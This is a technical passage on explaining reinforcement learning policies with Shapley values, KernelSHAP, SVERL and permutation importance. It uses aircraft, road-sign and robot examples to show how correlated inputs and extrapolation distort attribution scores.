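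Chen and colleagues give a similar example in their 2022 survey, in which a model takes a person's height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, being male gets a value of 0 if the designers coded male as 0, but −10 if they coded it as 1. For Sundararajan and Najmi, one property of a good method is that its scores don't depend on such choices, so temperature should get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A fixed baseline meets this requirement if the analyst converts it along with the input, but a default of zero doesn't, because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures.

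Using the average of each feature as the baseline avoids the dependence on coding, but the average may not be a possible state either. For the aircraft it is (1/2, 1/2), which is not in the log. For a linear policy, the mean baseline still gives the same values as the full background data. If feature i has coefficient βᵢ and mean x̄ᵢ, its value is βᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) in both cases. At (1, 1) the clock-only policy gives the clock 1 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/2. For both-needed, which multiplies its inputs, the mean baseline gives each input 3/8, while the full background data gives 1/4.

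With background data, an input's Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values computed using each background row as the baseline. Captum accepts a separate baseline for each input row, so an analyst can copy the state many times, pair each copy with a different log row and average the results.

The results also depend on how background values are drawn. In the aircraft example, each background row takes all its values from the same moment in the log. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, and their 2014 method draws from a distribution in which the features are independent. In this example, either method would make a quarter of the background rows (1, 0) and a quarter (0, 1). The both-needed policy's average output with nothing known would then be 1/4 instead of 1/2, and each input would get 3/8. Drawing whole rows keeps the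 starting points realistic, but the rows in the middle of a pass still mix values from different moments.

### KernelSHAP: the same values by regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the same Shapley values in a different way. It samples coalitions instead of orderings, computes their payoffs and fits a linear model to them. The linear model predicts the payoff of S as β₀ plus the sum of βᵢ over the features in S. The fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if each coalition has the weight

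W(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match their payoffs exactly. Very small and very large coalitions count the most. With 20 features, a coalition of one has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten.

For the both-needed policy at (1, 1), β₀ must be 1/2 and the clock and gauge coefficients must add up to 1/2. The payoff with only the clock known is 1/2, so an exact fit would require a clock coefficient of 0, and the same is true for the gauge. The two coefficients cannot both be 0, so the closest fit gives 1/4 to each.

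Neither approach is always more efficient. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each coalition with its complement converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that handled each feature separately and sampled adaptively did better. KernelSHAP with marginal replacement runs the policy on the same kinds of mixed rows as the ordering method.

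### From single states to one score per input

To score each input over a whole log, analysts usually average its absolute Shapley values across many states. Under the clock-only policy, the clock's value at (0, 0) is −1/2 and the gauge's is 0, because knowing that the flight has just begun lowers the expected throttling from 1/2 to 0. Under the both-needed policy, each input's value is −1/4. The absolute values are the same at (1, 1), so the clock and gauge score 1/2 and 0 under clock-only, 0 and 1/2 under gauge-only, and 1/4 each under both-needed.

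Averaging the signed values can't measure a feature's overall importance when the log also serves as background data, because the average is then zero for every feature of every policy. If the explained row and the background row are swapped and the ordering is reversed, the policy runs on the same sequence of inputs backwards, and every credit changes sign. In their 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid this cancellation by using the standard deviation of a feature's contributions as its overall importance.

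Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. A policy that throttles back early in the flight, f = 1 − x₁, has the same clock score as clock-only, although it does the opposite. Taking absolute values also makes the global score nonlinear. If the aircraft flips a fair coin at each step to choose between these two policies, its expected throttle setting is always 1/2. The clock's Shapley value is then 0 in every state, so the clock's global score is 0, whereas the average of the two policies' global scores is 1/2.

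The scores for the three aircraft policies equal their permutation scores from the previous section, but the two methods often give different scores. If the clock took all values between 0 and 1 equally often, clock-only's mean absolute Shapley value would be 1/4 and its permutation score 1/3. The methods also differ on a policy that throttles back only when the clock and gauge disagree. This policy never throttles back in a visited state, so v(∅) and v(N) are both 0. With only one input known, the average output is 1/2. Each input therefore adds 1/2 when it comes first and subtracts 1/2 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Shuffling either input makes the clock and gauge disagree in half the rows, so both permutation scores are 1/2. An input can therefore affect the policy and still have a Shapley value of 0, although nullity guarantees that every unused input has a value of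 0.

Too few orderings can also inflate the global score. In the last example, an estimate from 25 passes has a standard error of about 0.14. Positive and negative errors no longer cancel once the analyst takes absolute values, so each input would score about 0.11 on average instead of 0, however many states the log contained. Captum applies the same orderings to every row in a batch, so the errors in different rows are related and don't average out, even for signed values. Using more orderings reduces the error in both cases.

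### What more samples cannot correct

More orderings bring the estimate closer to the Shapley value of the chosen game, but that value may itself depend on outputs at implausible inputs. The aircraft has only two inputs and two kinds of log row, so its Shapley values can be worked out exactly. Suppose a neural network has learned the right actions in both visited states, 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Let its output be p at (1, 0) and q at (0, 1). With marginal replacement from the log, its values at (1, 1) are

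φ(clock) = (1 + p − q)/4

φ(gauge) = (1 + q − p)/4

Nothing in the log determines p or q. If training produces a network with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the clock gets 0.4 and the gauge 0.1. A second network, trained on the same log from different random starting weights, might have p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, which reverses the scores. Both networks would fly the aircraft identically. Sampling more orderings, or more background rows from the same log, would only make the estimates of each network's scores more precise.

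In a pass over 20 features, the first row comes from the background data and the last is the state to explain. The 19 rows in between mix the two, so 200 orderings require 4,200 calls to the policy, 3,800 of them on mixed rows. Some mixed rows may be ordinary states, especially if the features vary independently. Using more orderings does not change the expected share of mixed rows that are implausible.

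## Influence on actions, on value estimates and on return

Most of the scores described so far measure how much the policy's actions change. Someone deciding whether to trust an aircraft's policy may care more about whether the aircraft lands safely, and an input can have a large effect on one and none on the other. In the sepsis study, Gross measured both, using permutation scores for the choice of treatment and a pruning test for survival. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a value network alongside the policy to predict the return from each state, and an input can affect that prediction without affecting the action or the return.

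### The three targets of SVERL

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) introduced the SVERL framework in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* to distinguish these meanings. In the 2025 version of the framework, Beechey and colleagues call them behaviour, predictions and outcomes. The three differ only in their characteristic function.

For behaviour, the payoff is the probability of an action a when the agent knows only the features in S:

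v(S) = E[π(a | X) | X_S = x_S]

Here X is a randomly chosen visited state and π(a | X) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that state. SVERL uses conditional replacement, because the formula averages over the visited states that match the explained state x on the known features. Marginal replacement would also fit the framework. For a continuous action such as a throttle setting, the formula uses the expected action instead of the probability.

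For predictions, the payoff is the average predicted return over the same matching states, where V̂(X) is the prediction for state X:

v(S) = E[V̂(X) | X_S = x_S]

For outcomes, the payoff is the expected return from state x when the agent can't see the features outside S in that state. Whenever it is in x, it chooses its action using the averaged probabilities from the behaviour formula. In every other state, it sees all the features and follows its usual policy. The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides the features in every state and averages the resulting Shapley values over the visited states.

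The road-sign example shows how influence on actions, on value estimates and on return differ. At the first junction, the vehicle follows the 10-mile sign to the right, although the route to the left is equally long. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle turns left and arrives, but a right turn would have taken it off the map and ended the episode. Each action has a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, without discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

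| Junction | Payoff | Nothing known | Either feature known | Both known | Shapley value of direction | Shapley value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return achieved | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Return predicted | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
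| Second | Return achieved | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Return predicted | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but doesn't affect the return, because both routes are equally long. At the second junction, a vehicle that can't read the sign turns at random and gets 9 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 4. Reading the sign there raises the average return by 5, and the two features share this gain. The first sign lowers the predicted return because it shows that the vehicle still has far to go, so this effect doesn't measure how useful the sign is.

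An input's influence on actions can also differ from its influence on return when every choice affects the return. In one small grid world in the 2023 paper, the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move in a certain square, but the two contribute equally to the return. The horizontal coordinate also makes the worst move more likely, which a score for the best move alone can't show. In another grid, an input contributes negatively to the return because it makes a poor move more likely.

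An outcome score measures only the benefit of observing a feature. As *BXRL* (2026) points out, a feature can strongly affect the environment's dynamics and still score zero if the agent doesn't need it for its decisions. The aircraft's fuel level determines whether the clock-only policy completes a flight, but hiding the gauge from that policy changes nothing. *BXRL* also suggests replacing return with another measure of behaviour, which for the aircraft could be the number of sudden throttle changes per flight.

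### Why a value network does not explain performance

Several research groups had already applied SHAP, the software package that includes KernelSHAP, to value networks. A value network predicts how well the agent will do if its policy still receives all its inputs. Hiding a feature from the value network leaves the policy's actions unchanged, so the feature's score doesn't show how well the agent would do without it.

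Shapley values for predicted return can give credit to an input that the agent doesn't need. In a grid with four non-terminal squares, the best move is always north, so an agent could follow the optimal policy without seeing either coordinate. The return from moving north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones, so the average prediction is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. Revealing that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the horizontal coordinate is already known. The vertical coordinate therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5 for the prediction but 0 for the return achieved.

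A feature can also have no influence on the predicted return but a large influence on the return achieved. In noughts and crosses, an optimal player facing an optimal opponent always draws, so the predicted return is 0 in every state and each square gets a Shapley value of 0. Beechey and colleagues examine a position where the opponent has two marks in a line and the player will lose unless it blocks the third square. Those two marks have the largest Shapley values for the return achieved, since a player that couldn't see them might not block.

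An input can even help the agent while lowering the predicted return. The 2025 paper gives an example from a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with two-letter codes made of A and B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue has a positive value for the agent's next guess and for its return, because it narrows the choice to AB and BA. Its value for the prediction is negative, because if neither letter had been right, the agent would have known the code was BB.

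In 2023, Beechey and colleagues wrote that Shapley values of a value function have no relation to the agent's performance or behaviour. In 2025, they treated these values as a way to answer a separate question about predictions. The later position is more useful because an operator who monitors a system through its predicted return has good reason to ask which inputs affect the prediction.

### A small change of action that ends the flight

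An input with a minor influence on the action can have a major influence on the return, as the aircraft example shows. Suppose the aircraft's policy is f = 0.97x₁ + 0.03x₂, where x₁ is the clock and x₂ the gauge. This policy chooses 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), as the three earlier policies do. Suppose also that, late in the flight with low fuel, the aircraft lands safely only if it throttles back by at least 0.98. The return is 1 for a safe landing and 0 otherwise. With marginal replacement from the log, the payoffs at (1, 1) are as follows.

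| Known inputs | Average action | Probability of a safe landing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Clock | 0.985 | 1/2 |
| Gauge | 0.515 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values for the action are 0.485 for the clock and 0.015 for the gauge. For the return, both inputs get 0.25. The clock's value for the action is more than 30 times the gauge's, even though a false "full" reading on the gauge is enough to lose the aircraft.

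The table also shows why the return can't be calculated from the average action. When only the clock is known, the average action is 0.985, which is above the threshold. But the policy chooses 0.97 half the time, and the aircraft crashes whenever it does.

### SHAP values and return in six control tasks

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores based on actions predict an input's effect on return. They trained agents for a simulated lunar lander and five simulated robots that walk, run or swim. The policies have 8 to 27 inputs and set 2 to 8 continuous action values, such as engine thrusts or joint torques. The researchers explained the actions with KernelSHAP. They considered using the return as the payoff instead, but left this for future work because it takes more computation.

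They first examined how many background rows KernelSHAP needs. For each task they recorded ten episodes, which gave about 1,700 rows for the lander and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced each log to between 1 and 1,000 background rows, either by random sampling or by clustering similar rows and using the cluster centres. With each background set, they computed SHAP values for the same 1,000 states and compared them with the values from 1,000 background rows.

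With random sampling, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N background rows. Clustering gave smaller errors in all six tasks. With ten background rows for the swimming robot, the error estimated from the fitted curves was about 0.10 standard deviations of the actions for sampling and 0.02 for clustering. Five rows were enough to bring the error below the spread of the SHAP values. Engelhardt and colleagues recommend clustering, which takes seconds or minutes, while the SHAP calculation can take hours.

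These errors measure stability, which is how closely a small background set reproduces the result of a large one. They can't show whether the large set's result is correct, because the reference values come from the same method and the same ten episodes. If KernelSHAP creates implausible inputs with 1,000 rows, a closely matching result from five rows includes the effect of those inputs too. Clustering can also introduce states that were never visited, because a cluster centre, like a mean baseline, is an average of several rows.

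The second experiment compared SHAP scores with return. Each action value has its own SHAP values, so the researchers combined them into one score per feature. For each action value, they averaged the feature's absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states and divided by that action value's standard deviation. They then averaged the results across action values. To measure return, they ran the trained policy for 100 episodes with the feature fixed at its mean. If the scores predict performance, fixing a higher-scoring feature should result in a lower return, so the correlation between score and return should be negative.

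| Task | Inputs | Action values | Correlation between score and remaining return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 |

Five of the six correlations are clearly negative, so the SHAP scores are of some use in predicting performance. But the two strongest correlations are based on only eight features each, and in HalfCheetah the scores account for just 28% of the variation in return. The feature with the highest SHAP score would often not be the one whose removal lowers return the most.

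In Hopper, a one-legged robot, fixing any one of the 11 features caused almost the same collapse. Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new Hopper agents with one feature set to zero from the start. These agents reached a return of around 3,000 or more, except those without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's angular velocity. The original agent, with all its inputs, reached about 3,660. Missing information therefore can't explain the collapse in most cases, because an agent can learn to hop fairly well without it. Either the original policy had come to depend on every input, or it performed badly when given a constant value that it had never received in training.

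In the recordings of episodes where fixing a low-scoring feature badly reduced the return, the robot falls over, or the episode ends early because a joint or the body leaves its permitted range. These failures resemble the example of the aircraft that misses its throttle threshold by 0.01. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that SHAP scores are less reliable in tasks where the agent can fail suddenly, but they leave the explanation to future research.

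Two further results may not show up in a table of average returns. Fixing the angle of the swimmer's front tip produced either very good or very poor episodes, with little in between. Without the angle, the policy has no information about which side the tip is on, and the swimmer stops moving if the policy outputs the action for the wrong side. Fixing several features together also often ruined performance, even when fixing each one separately did little harm.

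The return experiment measures how much return the trained policy loses under one particular replacement, fixing a joint angle at its mean. It does not independently check whether the SHAP scores are correct, because fixing one angle while the rest of the body moves also creates implausible inputs, and a fall may be a reaction to those inputs.

### Why a sharp change over time can mislead

SHAP gives every feature a value at every time step, and Saulières describes charts that show these values as one curve per feature over an episode. Engelhardt and colleagues drew similar curves for the swimmer. The sideways speed of its front tip has a large positive value for the first rotor until about step 10, then a large negative one. The SHAP values at each step add up to the difference between the current action and the average action, so when the rotor's torque switches direction, at least one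 of the values has to jump with it. The change in sign therefore doesn't show that the tip's speed suddenly became more or less important.

The same thing happens under the clock-only policy, where the clock's Shapley value goes from −1/2 early to 1/2 late in the flight because the action changes from 0 to 1. The policy follows the same rule throughout, and the clock's influence is equally strong at both times.

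### Measuring return by running the altered policy

A log contains only the rewards that followed the original actions. To learn what return an agent would get without an input, an analyst has to run the policy in the environment until the episode ends, replacing the input at each step. Because chance can affect the return, the analyst usually needs several episodes for each set of hidden features.

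This takes a lot of computation. The earlier example with 20 features needed 4,200 policy calls. If each call becomes an episode of 1,000 steps, explaining one state takes 4.2 million calls and as many simulator steps. FastSVERL, from *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is one attempt to reduce this kind of computation. The altered policy may also crash, so these tests usually take place in simulation.

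The advantage is that later observations follow from the changed actions. Suppose an analyst feeds the clock-only policy a "late" reading at take-off. The aircraft throttles back immediately and burns less fuel, so its gauge may still read "full" late in the flight. The policy would then truly observe (1, 0), a combination that never appears in the log. Replacing the clock reading in a stored log would leave the later row at (1, 1), as if the aircraft had burned its fuel at the usual rate.

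*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) applies this approach to a policy that controls a robot arm. The policy receives images from an external camera and a wrist camera, measurements of the arm's position and a written instruction. For each of 30 simulated tasks, Kim and Park divided one successful run into three to six phases based on changes in the robot's movements. Each player in the Shapley calculation is one type of input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during the second phase. The payoff is the probability that the robot completes the task.

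Every altered run starts from the same initial state. When a type of input is available, the policy receives a new observation of the altered scene instead of a stored one from the successful run. When it is hidden, the policy receives a substitute such as an average image or a blank instruction. Kim and Park sampled 128 orderings per task, so a task with five phases and four types of input needs 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for each kind of substitute. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important type of input changed at least once between phases.

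To test the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the top one to five players and ran the policy again. On a summary score where higher means a greater loss of success, their Shapley rankings reached 0.81, rankings by the immediate change in action 0.67 and random rankings 0.28. The test favours methods that measure task success with the same substitutes, but it shows that a large change in action is an imperfect guide to task failure. A simpler method, which hides one player at a time and reruns the task, scored 0.78, which was not clearly different from the full Shapley calculation. Most of the advantage on this test may therefore come from running the environment. The Shapley rankings did better when Kim and Park kept only the top players and replaced all the others, although success was rare in that test under every method.

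The runs also show how later inputs can make up for earlier ones. Among pairs of players that seemed to duplicate each other's information, hiding the earlier player raised the later one's average contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082. Kim and Park had selected these pairs for that pattern, which exaggerates the effect, but a smaller group of pairs still showed it in new runs. The arm often completed the task without returning to its original path, like the vehicle in the road-sign example, which could reach its destination by either route.

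Kim and Park tested one policy on one simulated benchmark, and their phases depend on a single successful run per task. They also compared average images with grey, blurred and noisy ones as substitutes for the camera image. The rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, but Kim and Park caution that the sizes of the scores may partly reflect the policy's reaction to unfamiliar inputs. The similar rankings can't rule this out, because the camera would not normally produce any of the four substitutes.

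Running the environment shows what an action leads to, but the input that produced the action can still be implausible. In the take-off example, the policy first received a "late" clock reading with a full tank, and a neural network's response to that combination is an extrapolation. Conditional replacement avoids such combinations, but a changed action can still lead the agent to real states it has never visited.

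The two neural networks from the previous section fly identically but respond differently to implausible inputs, and this difference can determine the scores. Suppose that, late in the flight with low fuel, the probability of a safe landing equals how far the aircraft throttles back. With marginal replacement, the Shapley values for return then equal those for the action. The clock therefore gets most of the credit under one network and the gauge under the other, although both networks always land safely when given their true inputs.

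## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated with each other

Both methods create mixed rows, many of which could occur in an ordinary episode if the inputs varied independently. Correlation makes such rows unlikely or impossible, but the policy's outputs for them still affect the scores.

### From a broken link to a distorted score

Replacing a value without regard to the rest of its row can create an impossible input. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) contains an example from astronomy, in which one input is a density calculated from the size, width and length of a recorded image. Shuffling any one of the four breaks the equation that connects them, so the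 altered records could never come from a telescope. Many policies have inputs of this kind, such as a robot's position, its target's position and the distance between them.

When inputs are correlated, shuffling one of them produces rows in regions with little or no training data. Suppose two inputs each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In the log, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1) = 0.45, so they are more than 1.34 apart in only 0.3% of rows. Shuffling one of them raises that standard deviation to √2 = 1.41, which puts them more than 1.34 apart in about a third of rows.

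The policy still produces outputs for these rows, although training did little to constrain those outputs. The score averages these extrapolated outputs with the rest, giving them all equal weight.

Shapley sampling with marginal replacement breaks more of the correlations between inputs than feature permutation does, because it replaces many inputs at once. Suppose a policy has 20 inputs, two of which always move together. A mixed row separates this pair if it takes one value from the explained state and the other from the background row. In a random ordering of the 20 inputs, the two are on average 7 places apart, so an average of 7 of the 19 mixed rows in a pass separate them. If the 20 inputs form ten such pairs, an average of 18.9 of the 19 mixed rows separate at least one pair. Separating a pair is harmless only if the background row's values for it are similar to those in the explained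 state.

### A policy with a spike where no flight goes

A fourth policy for the aircraft, called spike, shows how large the distortion can be. Like the other three, it leaves the throttle alone at (0, 0) and throttles back fully at (1, 1). It outputs 10 when the tank is full late in the flight. The throttle setting only runs from 0 to 1, but a neural network's raw output can fall outside that range unless the designers limit it.

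| Clock x₁ | Gauge x₂ | Share of the log | Output of spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (early) | 0 (full) | half | 0 |
| 1 (late) | 1 (low) | half | 1 |
| 1 (late) | 0 (full) | never | 10 |
| 0 (early) | 1 (low) | never | 0 |

Shuffling the clock turns a quarter of the rows from (0, 0) into (1, 0), which changes the output by 10, and another quarter from (1, 1) into (0, 1), which changes it by 1. The clock's permutation score is therefore 10/4 + 1/4 = 2.75. Shuffling the gauge turns a quarter of the rows from (0, 0) into (0, 1), which doesn't change the output, and another quarter from (1, 1) into (1, 0), which changes it by 9. The gauge's score is 9/4 = 2.25.

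For the Shapley values at (1, 1), the payoffs with marginal replacement from the log are as follows.

| Known features | Outputs averaged | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Clock | 10 and 1 | 5.5 |
| Gauge | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Revealing the clock first adds 5, and revealing it second adds 0.5, so its Shapley value is 2.75. Revealing the gauge first adds nothing, and revealing it second subtracts 4.5, so its value is −2.25.

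In flight, this policy's action never varies by more than 1, yet both inputs have scores above 2. The negative Shapley value suggests that low fuel makes the policy throttle back less, although in every flight low fuel coincides with throttling back more. The axioms don't prevent this, since the two values add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires. Comparing the two methods doesn't help either. At (0, 0) the Shapley values are −2.75 and 2.25, so the mean absolute values match the permutation scores, but only because both methods use the same output at (1, 0). If that output were 1,000 instead of 10, the permutation scores would be 250.25 and 249.75, and the flights would still be the same.

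The scores also depend on where the analyst records the output. If the aircraft's controls reduce any setting above 1 to 1, the action recorded after that step is 1 at (1, 0). The policy is then identical to clock-only, so the gauge's permutation score drops from 2.25 to 0.

Borgonovo and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of Boston house prices, using a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. The average price in the data is 22.5. For a house worth 8.8, which the model valued at 6.0, the local tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. One of the mixed rows used to compute this value had a predicted price of −1,000.

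A score larger than the whole range of the policy's actions is thus a clear warning. An analyst can also compare the distribution of outputs on mixed rows with the distribution on real ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) does this for a synthetic outlier-detection task and finds that the two are very different. But similar distributions don't prove that the scores are sound, because the two neural networks described earlier produce only ordinary-looking outputs, yet they fly identically and have opposite scores.

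People can also exploit this weakness deliberately. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for realistic inputs. The researchers could make the Shapley values show no contribution from that feature by changing only the models' outputs for unrealistic inputs.

### Ten features with known coefficients

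A spike of this size is an invented example, so it doesn't show how badly ordinary models are affected. Earlier simulation studies had found that permutation scores favour correlated features, and Hooker and Mentch set out to explain why. They generated data from a formula with ten features, so that they knew the right answer:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

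Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂. The researchers linked these two with a Gaussian copula by drawing two correlated normal values and converting each to its percentile. They compared correlations of 0 and 0.9. Because all ten features have the same spread, their coefficients give the correct order of importance in both cases.

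The experiment used 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 rows for each correlation value. A random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model were trained on each dataset, and the features were then ranked by permutation score from 1 (least important) to 10. Based on their coefficients, x₁ to x₅ tie for ranks 4 to 8 (an average of 6), x₉ has rank 9 and x₁₀ has rank 10.

With no correlation, the linear models, forests and networks all ranked the features correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, only the linear models still did. The forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is 20% larger. The later journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), concludes that permutation importance scores can "vastly over-emphasize"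 correlated features.

To study the effect of sample size, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that both should rank below x₃, x₄ and x₅. They tried seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and six sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation made x₁ and x₂ appear more important than the three features with larger coefficients. Larger samples removed this error only when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the ranks of x₁ and x₂ (higher means more important) fell as the sample grew but never dropped below 5. The correct average rank is 4, because x₁, x₂ and x₈ tie for ranks 3 to 5.

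More data helps in this simulation because even a strong copula occasionally produces a row with a high x₁ and a low x₂, but the aircraft's log would have no row at (1, 0) however many flights it covered.

Correlation does not always inflate a neural network's scores. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the main experiment with different software and got a different result for networks. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests' scores for x₁ and x₂ rose, but the networks' scores stayed close to those without correlation. The networks had learned the linear formula almost perfectly, with an average squared error of about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise. The forests' error was 0.12. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) found that ordinary permutation and Shapley rankings agreed closely with those of a method designed to avoid extrapolation when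 the model extrapolated reliably. A policy's good performance in the states it visits is not evidence that it extrapolates reliably.

### Why forests and networks err differently

Hooker and Mentch examined the errors using a simpler formula, y = x₁ + noise, in which x₂ has no effect. They drew 200 rows with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ and repeated the exercise 100 times.

A decision tree divides the feature space into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average response of the training rows in each one. Suppose a shuffle gives a low x₂ to a row in which both features were high. Almost no training rows have similar values, so the leaf containing the new row must extend into a region with more data. In some trees, that leaf includes rows where both features are high, and the prediction stays correctly high. In others, it includes rows where both are low, and the prediction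 drops. If three quarters of the trees predict 0.9 and a quarter predict 0.1, the forest's average falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and permutation importance wrongly attributes the drop to x₂.

Hooker and Mentch point out that this explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why x₁ and x₂ both gain importance when they have equal effects. They add that when two features rise together and both increase y, their joint effect is large. The trees therefore split on them more often and follow them more closely near the ends of their range.

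Neural networks have no such systematic pull towards the nearest data. The predictions of 100 networks trained on data from the simpler formula differed from each other much more in the empty corners than near the data. Such errors don't cancel in the score, even if they are as often too high as too low. If the true change in output is d and the network adds an error with mean 0 and variance s², the average squared change is d² + s², so extra variability can only raise the score.

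A forest retrained on similar data tends to repeat its error, so stable scores aren't evidence that the scores are correct. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to disagree, which exposes the problem, but an analyst with only one trained policy can't see the disagreement.

### Why the linear model is unaffected

In a linear model, the terms for the other features cancel out of the change in prediction, so an impossible row gives the same change as a possible one and the score stays at 2b² Var(x) regardless of correlation. The forests and networks also ranked the features correctly when all the features were independent. In these simulations, the scores were wrong only when a flexible model was fitted to correlated features.

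However, a linear regression can still be flexible if it includes products of features, as the house-price model of Borgonovo and colleagues did. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised that model's average squared error by about 220. The prices have a variance of 84, and if the features were independent and the model accurate, the increase could be at most about twice that. When the researchers restricted the shuffling to more plausible values, the increase was 0.72.

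A linear model's coefficients can also be uncertain, even if the scores reflect them correctly. In the aircraft example, f = x₁, f = x₂ and any weighted average of the two fit the log perfectly, so the score depends on which one training produced.

A related problem arises when the analyst scores prediction error instead of changes in output. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) proves that, in a linear model, an irrelevant feature correlated with relevant ones can keep a nonzero score no matter how many test rows are used. With limited training data, the fit gives the irrelevant feature a small coefficient that partly offsets errors in the other coefficients, and shuffling the feature removes this offset. The score is therefore misleading about the process that generated the data, even though it is accurate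 for the fitted model.

Chamma and colleagues also tested a deep neural network on simulated data with 300 rows and 100 features, grouped in blocks with correlations from 0 to 0.8. As the correlation increased, significance tests based on ordinary shuffling gave false positives for more than the intended 5% of irrelevant features. The ranking of features suffered less, since shuffling still separated relevant from irrelevant features almost as well as a method based on conditional replacement.

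### Why policies are especially exposed

Most of this evidence comes from predictive models trained on fixed datasets. A policy trained by reinforcement learning helps generate its own training data, which creates further correlations between its inputs.

A successful controller keeps the system close to a narrow path. A good autopilot holds speed, pitch and altitude in balance, so these inputs become more closely related in the log than the laws of flight require. As the policy improves, states off that path become rare in the data. The policy's actions in those states have little effect on the return, so training does little to correct them. Results in the simulations with weak correlations improved as the sample grew, but running the same policy for longer mostly adds rows along the same path.

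Random exploration early in training may have taken the agent to states that the finished policy never reaches, so the training data may include some combinations missing from the final log. The network may still respond sensibly to these combinations, or later training may have overwritten what it learned about them. An analyst who kept the training data could check how close the altered rows are to that data as well as to the final log. A policy that imitates an expert usually lacks this early variety because its training data come from the expert's path.

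Two policies for the same task can also visit different states, so an altered row of inputs may be ordinary for one policy but require the other to extrapolate, even when both are analyzed with the same method.

### Extrapolation and shared credit

Some of the disagreement about correlated inputs is about attribution, which is how to divide credit between features that carry the same information. Molnar and colleagues distinguish this problem from extrapolation. The attribution problem remains even when the policy's output is known and sensible for every combination of inputs.

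Suppose the aircraft's policy is the average of its two inputs, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. It chooses the same actions in flight as the other policies and outputs 1/2 at both unvisited states. Shuffling either input changes the action by 1/2 in half the rows, so the clock and the gauge each score 1/4. That is half the clock's score under clock-only, because the input that isn't shuffled still contributes its half of the action.

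Each score shrinks further as the number of copies grows. If ten identical clocks have equal weight, each one scores 0.05. With squared changes, each scores 0.005 and the ten scores add up to 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a single clock that the policy relies on entirely. An analyst who discarded every input with a low score might discard all ten.

*Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) warns that shuffling can underestimate the importance of correlated features because the model can get similar information from another feature, whereas Hooker and Mentch found that shuffling overestimates it. These findings are compatible because scores fall when a model spreads its reliance over several inputs, while extrapolation tends to raise them, and both effects can be present in the same score.

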